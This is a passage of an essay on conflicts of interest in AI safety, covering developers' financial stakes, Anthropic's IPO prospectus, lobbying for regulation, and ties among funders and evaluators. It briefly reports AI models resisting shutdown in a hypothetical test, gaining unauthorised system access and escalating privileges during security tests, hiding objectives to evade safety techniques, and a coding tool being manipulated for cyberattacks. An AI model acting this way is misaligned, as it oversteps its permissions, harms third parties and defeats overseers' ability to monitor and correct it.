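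None of the experiments described here involved AI risk specialists or AI developers' staff, but an experimenter could test both groups. She might recruit specialists and developers' product engineers, and give everyone a report of a safety test on an unnamed AI model. Every copy would describe the same method, but a randomly chosen half of each group would read that the model had tried to avoid being shut down in 40 of 100 trials, and the other half that it had never done so. Participants would then rate the method from 1 to 10. If the specialists rated it 7 on average with the alarming result and 5 with the reassuring one, and the engineers' averages were reversed, both groups would be applying a double standard.

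They might have good reasons for this, since someone with strong evidence that models resist being shut down should suspect a mistake when a test finds no sign of it. To separate motives from earlier beliefs, the experimenter could assign the stakes, as in the mock lawsuit. Half the participants would prepare to argue for releasing the model and half for delaying it, and everyone would earn a bonus for privately predicting the result of a repeat test. Some would learn their role before reading the report and others afterwards. If having a stake distorts how people read evidence, the two sides' predictions should differ more among those who knew their role before reading.

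Comparing the double standards of specialists and engineers would require about 512 people, or 128 for each combination of profession and report. That would give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference if ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points. Field's reading test had about 22 people for each text.

Bosten and Kleinberg suggest the cheaper approach of comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company. For AI risk, one could collect dated estimates of the danger from people who later joined a developer and from similar people who turned down an offer. If the two groups agreed at first and the recruits then became less worried, their new interests might be the cause. But they might also have learned something reassuring inside the company. People who later left would help distinguish these explanations, because they would lose the salary but keep what they had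 learned.

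## What AI developers have said and done when money was at stake

Nobody has run such experiments on AI developers, so outsiders have to judge them by what they have said and done. Since 2023 the heads of several leading developers have warned that AI could endanger humanity, which companies trying to hide a danger would be unlikely to do. But most of these warnings did the developers little harm, and developers still decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to sell. A warning is better evidence when it harms the person or company that makes it, so it helps to consider how much harm each statement did to its source.

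### What the developers have at stake

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. By the end of the first day's trading it was worth about $1.75 trillion, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*, put the employees' combined holdings at $232 billion, or about $44 million for each of 5,300 people. The holdings of a few hundred early recruits raise that average, but Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimated that as many as 2,800 employees, just over half, held more than $10 million each. A 10% fall in the share price would cost the average employee $4.4 million.

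The seven founders held about $19.9 billion each and have pledged to give away 80% of it. That would leave each of them with about $4 billion, and a founder who plans to give shares away still has reason to want them to be valuable.

OpenAI has not yet gone public. In November investors valued it at $1.25 trillion, less than the $1.5 trillion it had first sought, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). The company depends heavily on investors' confidence. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* puts its third-quarter revenue at about $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion.

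Releasing a model late can be very expensive. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Anthropic would still have to pay its bills during a delay. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a Wall Street Journal estimate that the company owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, most of it under contracts it can't cancel. That averages roughly $1 billion a week.

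The cost of a delay depends on what competitors do. If Anthropic held back a new model for six months while its rivals released theirs, many customers would switch. If every developer waited, customers would have nothing newer to switch to, and Anthropic would lose much less. A developer therefore has a much stronger financial reason to oppose a rule that slows it alone than a rule that slows every developer.

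### Two theories and what they predict

One theory is that developers play down the danger of AI to avoid delays and regulation, which Geoffrey Hinton believes many people in large companies do. The other is that developers play up the danger, either to advertise how powerful their products are or to bring about rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

| What outsiders can observe | If developers play the danger down | If developers play it up |
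|---|---|---|
| Public statements | Reassuring and short on detail | Alarming, with emphasis on how capable the models are |
| Proposed laws | Opposition to most of them | Support for laws that large companies can afford and small ones can't |
| Accidents with their own models | Silence unless a law or a leak forces them to speak | Publicity for accidents that make the models look formidable |
| Statements to investors | As little as the law allows | Especially vivid warnings, if the aim is to impress investors |

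A third possibility is that developers say what they believe. Alarming speeches and support for regulation can't show whether an executive sincerely fears AI or is exaggerating, because he would do both in either case. A sincere executive and an exaggerating one should behave differently when honesty would lose the company money, for example when a model fails a safety test the week before a profitable release.

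### The accusers and the replies

Andreessen's 2023 essay set out the second theory. He wrote that big technology companies "stand to make more money if regulatory barriers are erected" (quoted in Fudzilla, 2023), because the government would then protect a cartel of approved AI vendors from start-ups and open-source software. "The problem with the Bootleggers", his term for those who would profit from regulation, "is that they win" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2023), and he expected sincere campaigners to help them without meaning to.

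Two prominent AI researchers made similar accusations that October. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and once taught OpenAI's Sam Altman, accused technology leaders of spreading the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct" to bring about tough rules, Business Insider reported. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", according to Futurism. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets to shape the rules meant to restrain it.

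In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

The accused have mostly denied the charge. Hassabis told CNBC that DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture, but this is weak evidence because a guilty executive would deny it too. The record of Amodei worrying about AI in 2013 is a better answer, though only to part of the charge. It suggests that he believes in the danger, but Andreessen and Sacks also accuse companies of using the danger to get rules that suit them. Someone who sincerely believes in the danger can still do that, and may hardly notice that he is doing it.

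The accusers have interests too. Andreessen and Sacks are technology investors. LeCun worked for Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, favours "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. By August 2026 most of the industry's leaders had published their opinions on regulation, which Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes as "competing theories of danger". Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, feared that a few gatekeepers would control AI. Amodei feared that dangerous abilities would spread faster than anyone could contain them. Nvidia can sell more chips if there are more AI developers, while Anthropic gains if its rivals can't give away models nearly as good as its own. Each man holds the opinion one would expect from his business interests, so an outsider can't learn much about the danger from any of them.

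Some of the evidence about motives is also poor. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that people he trusted, whom he did not name, had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Sacks, a co-host of the podcast, called this "hubristic" and repeated his charge of regulatory capture (Fortune, 2026). Even if Baker's account was accurate, it would show that Amodei expects AI to be extremely powerful, which he would say whether he was sincerely worried about AI or trying to sell it.

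### The extinction statement and Hinton's departure

In May 2023 Altman and other AI executives signed a short public statement about "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI". SiliconANGLE (2023) reported 375 signatories besides Altman, including computer scientists and other academics. The statement is evidence against a simple version of the first theory, because a company that wanted the public to think AI was harmless would not have let its chief executive sign.

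Signing the warning does much less to show whether the executives were sincere. They did not have to delay a product or spend any money, and their names appeared alongside those of respected scientists. An executive who thought extinction very unlikely but liked the publicity could have signed as easily as one who was deeply worried. But the academics had no model to sell, so marketing can't explain why they signed.

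When Hinton left Google the same year, he gave up his position, and his warnings could no longer serve as advertising for an employer. His departure also supports the theory that developers play down the danger, since he evidently thought he could not say everything he wanted as an employee. Google need not have tried to silence him, because an employee may keep quiet about his company's business to avoid embarrassing his colleagues.

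### Warnings that also advertise

Sacks's attack in October 2025 responded to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Someone who feared AI or someone selling it could describe it this way, because a mysterious creature sounds both dangerous and impressive.

Clark's essay brought a public attack from the government's leading official on AI, which no company would want, so the response is informative about Anthropic's motives. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic and the administration were "extremely lined up" on many subjects, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Market Briefs quotes a statement from Amodei promising to speak honestly about risks and benefits and to work with anyone serious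 about "getting this right". If Anthropic had hoped that alarming essays would win it favourable federal rules, they weren't working. But Sacks had complained mostly about state laws, and a company could gain from those even while antagonising federal officials.

Soon afterwards, according to The Decoder, LeCun accused companies such as Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into accepting rules that would shut out open-source competitors. Anthropic had reported that hackers used its coding tool in a cyberattack with almost no human oversight, and the American senator Chris Murphy had responded by calling for tougher regulation.

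The report was partly an admission of failure. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated the tool in September 2025 to attack roughly 30 targets and had broken into a few of them. Potential customers could conclude that Anthropic's safeguards had been too weak, but also that its product was good enough for government hackers and that the company was alert enough to catch them. The episode fits poorly with the theory that developers hide danger, but it is consistent with both sincerity and exaggeration. Outsiders could test LeCun's charge by checking whether the attack was as automated as the report claimed.

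Disclosing failures that make a developer look merely careless would be better evidence of honesty, because such disclosures are unlikely to help sell its products. For example, Anthropic has told investors that someone could inadvertently disable its safeguards.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

One of Anthropic's positions has clearly hurt its business, though it concerned how people should use AI, not how likely AI is to cause extinction. The company refused to let the American government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply-chain risk". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that a federal district court largely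 sided with Anthropic in August on whether the declaration was legal, but that a divided appeals panel upheld it in September.

Anthropic has warned investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could damage its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases or buy elsewhere. A company that always did what was most profitable would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's refusal may have pleased its staff and some customers, but it would have been a strange way to seek publicity, because the government could cut the company off from every federal agency.

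The episode makes it more believable that Anthropic would also accept a loss for safety. It doesn't show that the company would do so if the loss were larger or fewer people were watching, and it is very weak evidence about other developers.

### Asking for regulation

By July 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all lobbying for some kind of regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that these companies already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. It added that those lobbying hardest had the most to lose if AI development slowed down.

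Both points can be right, because some rules impose a fixed cost and others impose a delay. Suppose certifying a model costs $50 million. Anthropic's revenue over the year to September 2026 was about $35 billion, according to thezvi, so it would spend 0.14% of its revenue on certification. A start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half. A six-month wait before each release could be worse for the large company if its rivals were exempt, since most of its sales come from new models.

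A developer trying to burden its rivals would probably favour rules that require certification over rules that delay models, and oppose exemptions for small companies. One that mainly feared a catastrophe would probably accept an exemption for developers whose models were too weak to be dangerous, and support delaying its own models when necessary. A company's positions on these details are better evidence of its motives than whether it says it supports regulation.

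Hassabis's proposal that month fits the second theory fairly well. According to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis emerges as unifying voice for the AI industry* (2026), he called for a self-regulatory body of AI experts modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Many of the experts would presumably come from the largest developers, which would then help write rules for their competitors. But someone who sincerely wanted competent regulation might propose the same thing, since few people outside those companies have worked on the most advanced models.

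Amodei wants developers to "pace the frontier" by limiting how quickly they build more capable models. However, thezvi concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. A company worried about AI could have a good reason to wait for the others, because stopping alone might give the lead to a less careful competitor. A company that wanted to seem responsible without losing customers would probably do the same. A joint slowdown might even benefit the leading companies by giving everyone else less chance to overtake them. Holding back a finished model while rivals sold theirs would be much clearer evidence of concern.

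### Leaving before the share offering

Jacob Coxon resigned in protest about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. Coxon's own stake isn't known. According to the prospectus, Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion on 30 September, of which about $73 billion had vested. The other $46 billion was in unvested options, which employees usually lose when they resign.

In IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*, Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, said Anthropic had lost very few employees, and that they understood what they might give up by leaving. Because leaving could mean giving up a lot of money, a resignation over safety is good evidence of sincerity, though not necessarily of good judgement. For the same reason, the shortage of resignations is poor evidence that employees think the company is safe. An engineer with $20 million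 in unvested shares might be fairly worried and still decide to wait a year before leaving.

In the week that Coxon's resignation became news, his colleague Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Anthropic had submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026), so Hubinger was speaking while its lawyers were deciding how to describe the same risk to investors. If Anthropic had been trying to keep its staff from discussing the danger, one would not expect an employee to say this so soon before a share offering.

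### What Anthropic told investors

A company selling shares to the American public must publish a prospectus that includes the main risks to its business. Investors can sue if the prospectus misstates or leaves out something important. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, The State of AI predicted that the company would translate the risk of extinction into more familiar business risks, such as lawsuits, new regulations and damage to its reputation.

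In its IPO prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, no other company in modern history had gone to such extremes in a share offering. The risk section ran to 69,800 words.

The length is less remarkable than it sounds. Quantinuum's prospectus contained 50,400 words on risk, although Meta's earlier one had only 15,600. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News, for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. The law encourages this, because a company is much more likely to be sued for leaving out a risk that materialises than for including one that doesn't. Anthropic's lawyers would probably have wanted a sentence about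 extinction even if everyone at the company had thought it very unlikely.

Mills called the prospectus unusually candid, while thezvi thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot", because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most problems with controlling AI as ordinary engineering. They were using different standards. Anthropic's warning is extreme compared with other companies' prospectuses, but mild compared with what its own leaders have said. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. The prospectus says that AI "could" pose an existential risk, which would be just as accurate if the chance were one in a thousand.

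Anthropic's prospectus was more restrained than its chief executive's interviews, which is evidence against the theory that developers talk about extinction to impress investors. If they did, a prospectus would be a natural place for their most dramatic warnings. The difference fits the first theory better, at least as a description of how the company speaks to prospective investors. But lawyers make everything in a prospectus sound duller, including the product's benefits, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

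A warning about extinction is also less likely than most risk disclosures to deter investors. The chance that AI might kill everyone gives an investor no financial reason to prefer government bonds to Anthropic's shares, since neither would then be of any use to him. thezvi joked that Anthropic's shares and its bonds would perform identically in that case. The share price gives no sign that the warning put buyers off. Anthropic sold the shares above its first price range of $70 to $78, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The company's expected value had fallen by about a quarter between mid-August and the publication of the prospectus, but slower sales growth could explain that.

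A company takes a greater legal risk by warning of smaller disasters than of extinction, because shareholders could sue over a smaller disaster. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In one case a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more passwords, changed the system's settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic also said that a catastrophe could cost more than the entire insurance industry could cover, and that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives. These admissions could lead to lawsuits and new regulations, so they deserve more weight than the sentence about extinction, though some of them also serve as evidence of how capable the models are.

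Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to people other than investors, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. His complaint is about the law, which exists to protect people who buy shares, so the filing's brevity on public harms is weak evidence that Anthropic wants to hide them.

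OpenAI may provide a useful comparison if it lists its shares in 2027. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) quotes a description of September 2026 as "an ill-advised moment to go public". OpenAI's lawyers would have to decide how to describe a danger that Altman has already called a risk of extinction, and they would know how investors reacted to Anthropic's wording.

### Developers as judges of their own models

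The motive to play danger down should be strongest when a company assesses its own model, because an unfavourable judgement can stop that model from earning money, while a general warning about AI applies to every developer. Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it can't guarantee its safeguards will be adequate.

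These judgements are vague enough to allow motivated reasoning. Suppose a new model misbehaves in 3 of 1,000 tests, and the company's engineers have to decide whether the tests were realistic. If they exclude two of the three failures as unrealistic, the failure rate falls from 0.3% to 0.1%. They may well be right, but engineers who own shares have a reason to examine the three failures more critically than the 997 successes, some of which may have come from equally unrealistic tests.

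The judgements may also become harder to make. Anthropic said its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. It warned that as the models get better at concealment, its ability to measure whether they have the aims it intends "may decline as a result". It also said that capabilities might advance faster than it could develop and test safety measures. A company determined to reassure investors would have left these points out, unless its lawyers required it to include them.

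Anthropic gave a more reassuring description of its models' break-ins, saying it had found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. That may be true, but Anthropic did the investigation itself and would lose money if the answer were different. Outside evaluators with enough access could give a more credible answer.

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so other shareholders can't outvote them if they keep this promise by delaying a model. But the promise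 depends on Anthropic's own confidence, so the company could keep it and still release a dangerous model if its staff had persuaded themselves that it was safe.

The share offering offers a chance to look for such an effect. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell up to another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. Until then, they have a particularly strong interest in a high share price. If money affects their judgement, Anthropic should be quicker to declare its models safe during these months than afterwards, and outsiders who repeat its tests should find more missed problems in the tests from these months than in later ones.

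## Financial and personal ties among the specialists

Some AI risk specialists have money or close relationships at stake in the organisations they fund, test or try to regulate. Four such cases are well documented, and in two of them the people concerned changed course only after outsiders complained. None of them shows that a tie altered anyone's estimate of the danger. The most recent case involves shares in Anthropic, which give specialists a financial reason to play the danger down.

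### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Under the agreement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety work. Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed on the grant's public page that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its own technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

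These ties could have affected the decision. Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with a leading AI company, and judged OpenAI and DeepMind the best fits, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". It didn't say whether those advisers included Amodei and Christiano. If they did, two OpenAI employees helped decide that OpenAI was worth funding. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the grant was much larger than its others in the field, but said that explaining its full thinking would be "prohibitively difficult", so outsiders couldn't tell how much it relied on trust in people it knew.

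These ties might have distorted Open Philanthropy's judgement of OpenAI, but they are less relevant to whether AI is dangerous. Open Philanthropy had already made AI risk a priority, and it would have needed somewhere to spend the money regardless of Karnofsky's engagement.

According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such ties a few months later, in August 2017, and removed most earlier disclosures from its website to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. One effective altruist suggested that it reconsider its rules on conflicts of interest, and another pointed out that staff with a conflict did not have to withdraw from the decision. Under later rules, Open Philanthropy asked staff who investigate grants to report relatives, partners, close friends and former employers internally at least once a year. Its lawyers then listed the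 conflicts serious enough to require action.

The OpenAI grant is probably the field's best-known example of a personal tie, partly because the funder disclosed it. The published record doesn't show whether later grants involved more such ties or fewer.

### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 California bill to impose safety requirements on developers of advanced AI. He also co-founded Gray Swan, which sells tools for making AI systems more secure. Gray Swan launched publicly on 16 July 2024. Three days later, Pirate Wires (2024) reported that Gray Swan's products seemed well suited to supply the auditing data that the bill would require.

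Hendrycks said the article was full of errors and denied that Gray Swan planned to offer such audits, according to Transformer, a publication about AI policy. On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) repeated the denial and said it had no position on the bill. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his whole stake, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict", and stay on as an unpaid adviser.

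The denial answers only part of the accusation, because a law that made developers worry more about security could have brought Gray Swan customers even if the company never audited anyone. But Hendrycks's stake can't explain why he thought AI was dangerous, because he was already advising Elon Musk's company xAI on safety in 2023. At most, the stake could have affected what he wanted the bill to require. He gave it up while the bill was still before the legislature, so he would no longer have profited as a shareholder if the bill had become law. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

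It is unclear how much Hendrycks gave up. Astral Codex Ten first claimed that he had given away about $20 million in AI company equity, then added in a footnote that his Gray Swan stake was worth far less. The $20 million was equity in xAI that Hendrycks says he turned down. The post was written in support of the bill, and the mistake made an ally look better.

Hendrycks told TIME that, to avoid conflicts of interest, he held no xAI equity and took a salary of $1 a year. The journalist Goldman (2024) reported in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that Hendrycks said Scale AI, a data company, would pay him $12 a year as an adviser. Such arrangements remove nearly all of the financial interest but not the personal one, since an adviser who publicly criticised xAI might lose his influence there.

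Some of the bill's opponents had comparable interests. The Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li wrote an influential article against the bill. Astral Codex Ten quotes a complaint that the article did not mention that she had founded a billion-dollar AI start-up, or that one of its backers was Andreessen's firm, which was campaigning against the bill.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The problems were unpublished so that AI models could not learn the answers in training. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2% on them, when the previous best was 2%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

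More than 60 mathematicians helped write the FrontierMath problems, according to The Decoder. In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that nobody had actively told the mathematicians who was paying. AINews reported that Carina Hong, a mathematics student, said six contributors had told her they did not know about OpenAI's privileged access and would have reconsidered taking part if they had.

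Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised (Fortune, 2025). He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the funding until around the time of o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. But Epoch acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. The contract therefore explains why contributors didn't hear OpenAI's name, but not why many of them didn't know that any AI company was involved.

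OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see most of the solutions. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on them. Commenters replied that OpenAI could still benefit, because its engineers could test many experimental versions of a model on the problems and keep whichever changes raised the score. The resulting model could then do better on FrontierMath than on equally hard problems elsewhere.

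The obvious check was to test o3 on problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen. Besiroglu mentioned such a set, but Epoch's lead mathematician said it was still in development. He believed OpenAI's score himself, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until the set was ready. The set was planned to have 50 problems. A model with a true success rate of 25% would solve about 12 or 13 of them, though anything from 6 to 19 would be unsurprising. A model with a true rate of 2% would solve about one. Testing o3 on 50 problems could therefore show whether its score came almost entirely from OpenAI's earlier access, but not whether that access had raised it from 20% to 25%.

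Readers who took FrontierMath for an independent check on developers were mistaken about its independence, though the secrecy doesn't show that o3's score was wrong. A high score suited both the company and the risk researchers, though readers might have expected a conflict of interest to make one of them unhappy with it. OpenAI had a model to advertise, and an organisation that studies rapid AI progress gets more attention when progress is rapid.

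Some critics thought the main harm was that FrontierMath would help OpenAI build more powerful models. They suspected that certain contributors had taken part to help warn of dangerous AI, but had instead given OpenAI a good way to measure the results of its experiments. If so, dependence on a developer's money had led people worried about AI to speed up its development, which isn't what one would expect from specialists who were merely exaggerating the danger for gain.

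Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they agreed to take part, and to publish that information. It also said OpenAI had commissioned more problems.

### Shares in Anthropic

By 2026 the largest financial tie between the specialists and a developer was the ownership of shares in Anthropic. The company was valued at $1.5 trillion at its share offering, or about $1.1 trillion excluding stock options, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Some of the shareholders are safety researchers, and many employees have friends at, or plan to donate to, nonprofits that study AI risk.

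Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Earlier in the year, when the company was worth $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the pledges at $37.8 billion. Even that was nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had given away in its history. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a fund for public benefit.

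Much of this money may never reach the AI risk field. Donors also care about global health and animal welfare, and the founders can revoke their pledges, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. The shares fell below the offering price within a week. Still, if 1% of the founders' pledge went to AI risk work, that would be $1.1 billion.

The founders have turned very little of their wealth into cash. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that they sold more than 23 million shares in the offering. Anthropic (2026) gives the exact number, 23,648,646. At $83 each, those shares sold for $1.96 billion, or about $280 million per founder. That is between 1% and 2% of what each held, so their financial interest in the share price is almost unchanged.

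Several people from the 2017 case later acquired ties to Anthropic. The Amodeis left OpenAI and co-founded the company, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune Open Philanthropy was giving away, became an early investor. Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei and now works at Anthropic, where he led the rewriting of its safety policy. The new policy recommends that major developers pay independent bodies to review their safety claims, and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky wrote that this is difficult because many Anthropic employees belong to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best able to do the reviewing.

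Critics expect such donors to avoid groups that threaten their company. One predicted that they would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer wrote that organisations such as PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of advanced AI, were unlikely to get much of the money. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, accuses Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund it because the funder serves Anthropic's interests.

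Self-selection could produce the same preference without any financial motive, since people who think Anthropic should stop building advanced AI seldom work there. Either way, groups that wanted to make Anthropic safer would grow faster than groups that wanted to stop it, and outsiders might mistake their greater size for evidence of stronger arguments.

A nonprofit that relied on these donors would have to consider their feelings as well as the share price. Suppose it receives $4 million a year in Anthropic shares, then publishes a report that lowers the share price by 10%. The same number of shares is now worth $3.6 million. If a quarter of the donors also take offence and stop giving, the nonprofit loses another $0.9 million, more than twice what it lost from the price drop.

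So far, the political donations don't suggest that Anthropic's shareholders simply oppose regulation. The company gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety rules, and employees gave $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians. But those rules may suit Anthropic better than they suit its rivals.

### The evaluators' position

Outside evaluators have different rules about whose money they take. METR told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It said that it was usually stricter than this in practice and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI accepts money from large developers. The Center for AI Safety and two research groups, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had no published rule about donations from developers'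 staff. (Transformer has an interest of its own, since it discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.)

METR's minimum rule would allow a gift from an ordinary Anthropic engineer whose work had nothing to do with METR. A few such gifts hardly matter, but several hundred could make up a large part of a budget, and the donors would all own shares in the same company.

Evaluators that refuse donations from developers still depend on them for access. Only the developer can let an outsider test a model before its release, and it can decide how long the tests last and whether to invite the same evaluator next time. Free use of models or computing credits would be a payment in kind. If a developer gave an evaluator the $500,000 worth of computing its tests required, a harsh report could put that support at risk, just as it could a donation.

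Contracts can also restrict how results are checked after a test. Epoch may evaluate any company's model on FrontierMath and publish the result, but it can't share OpenAI's problems and answers without written permission. Other researchers who doubted a score would need OpenAI's consent to repeat the test.

Needing access to models is likely to make evaluators more reassuring. But they also have a reason to report problems, because clients and donors may lose interest in an evaluator that never finds any. It would be easier to judge which pressure is stronger if two evaluators, one with guaranteed access and one without, tested the same model.

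### Whether alarm pays

People in both government and industry have accused specialists of profiting from alarm. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, and David Sacks of the White House separately alleged that some AI safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaire backers. Safety groups called the allegations an attempt to intimidate critics.

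Most of the main arguments about specialists' self-interest appeared in an online discussion of why AI experts expect more danger than superforecasters do. One commenter said that specialists' jobs and status depend entirely on the risk being high. Another replied that anyone who wanted to be rich and famous could find many better careers. A third thought job security was a poor explanation because people with these skills are in demand elsewhere. A fourth objected that, with small changes, the same accusation would apply equally well to nuclear or climate experts, or to developers who call AI safe.

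AI developers seem to pay more than nonprofits. Anthropic was offering staff software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000, excluding shares (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). A commenter on the FrontierMath post cited an advertisement in which Epoch offered the project's leader $200,000 a year. The comparison is rough because the jobs differ and Epoch's was a contract for about seven months. Epoch's offer also shows that nonprofit work can pay well by most people's standards.

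A specialist's financial motive to exaggerate the danger of AI depends on how much she would lose if people stopped believing in it. An engineer who earns $200,000 at a nonprofit but could earn $320,000 at an AI developer has little financial reason to exaggerate, because she would probably end up richer if her job disappeared. A policy writer on $120,000 whose next-best job pays $80,000 would lose a third of his income. The accusation of exaggerating for money is therefore more plausible against people whose skills are worth little outside the field, and against the heads of organisations, who could not easily find an equivalent position elsewhere.

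The engineer's sacrifice suggests that she is sincere, but it also makes self-selection more likely, because hardly anyone would give up $120,000 a year to work on a danger they considered remote.

Status is harder to measure than pay, and someone can gain it while refusing money. Hendrycks earned $13 a year from his two advisory roles, yet he advised one of the world's richest men and helped draft a bill that passed both houses of California's legislature. He would have had much less influence if nobody had taken the danger from AI seriously. That gives him a possible motive, but climate scientists and cancer researchers have the same one.

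Shares probably matter far more than salary to specialists who work at a developer. A 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost its average employee $4.4 million, which is more than ten years' base pay at the rates Fore reports. Alarm about AI risk could plausibly cause such a fall. Goel reports in *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO* that Anthropic warned investors its public positions on safety and regulation could expose it to "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

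Anthropic seems aware of the problem. It has reportedly asked job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. One candidate admitted he would not be happy. The question may put off a few people who care only about money, but the company can't learn much about the rest from it, since most candidates can guess what it hopes to hear and some pay coaches thousands of dollars to prepare them.

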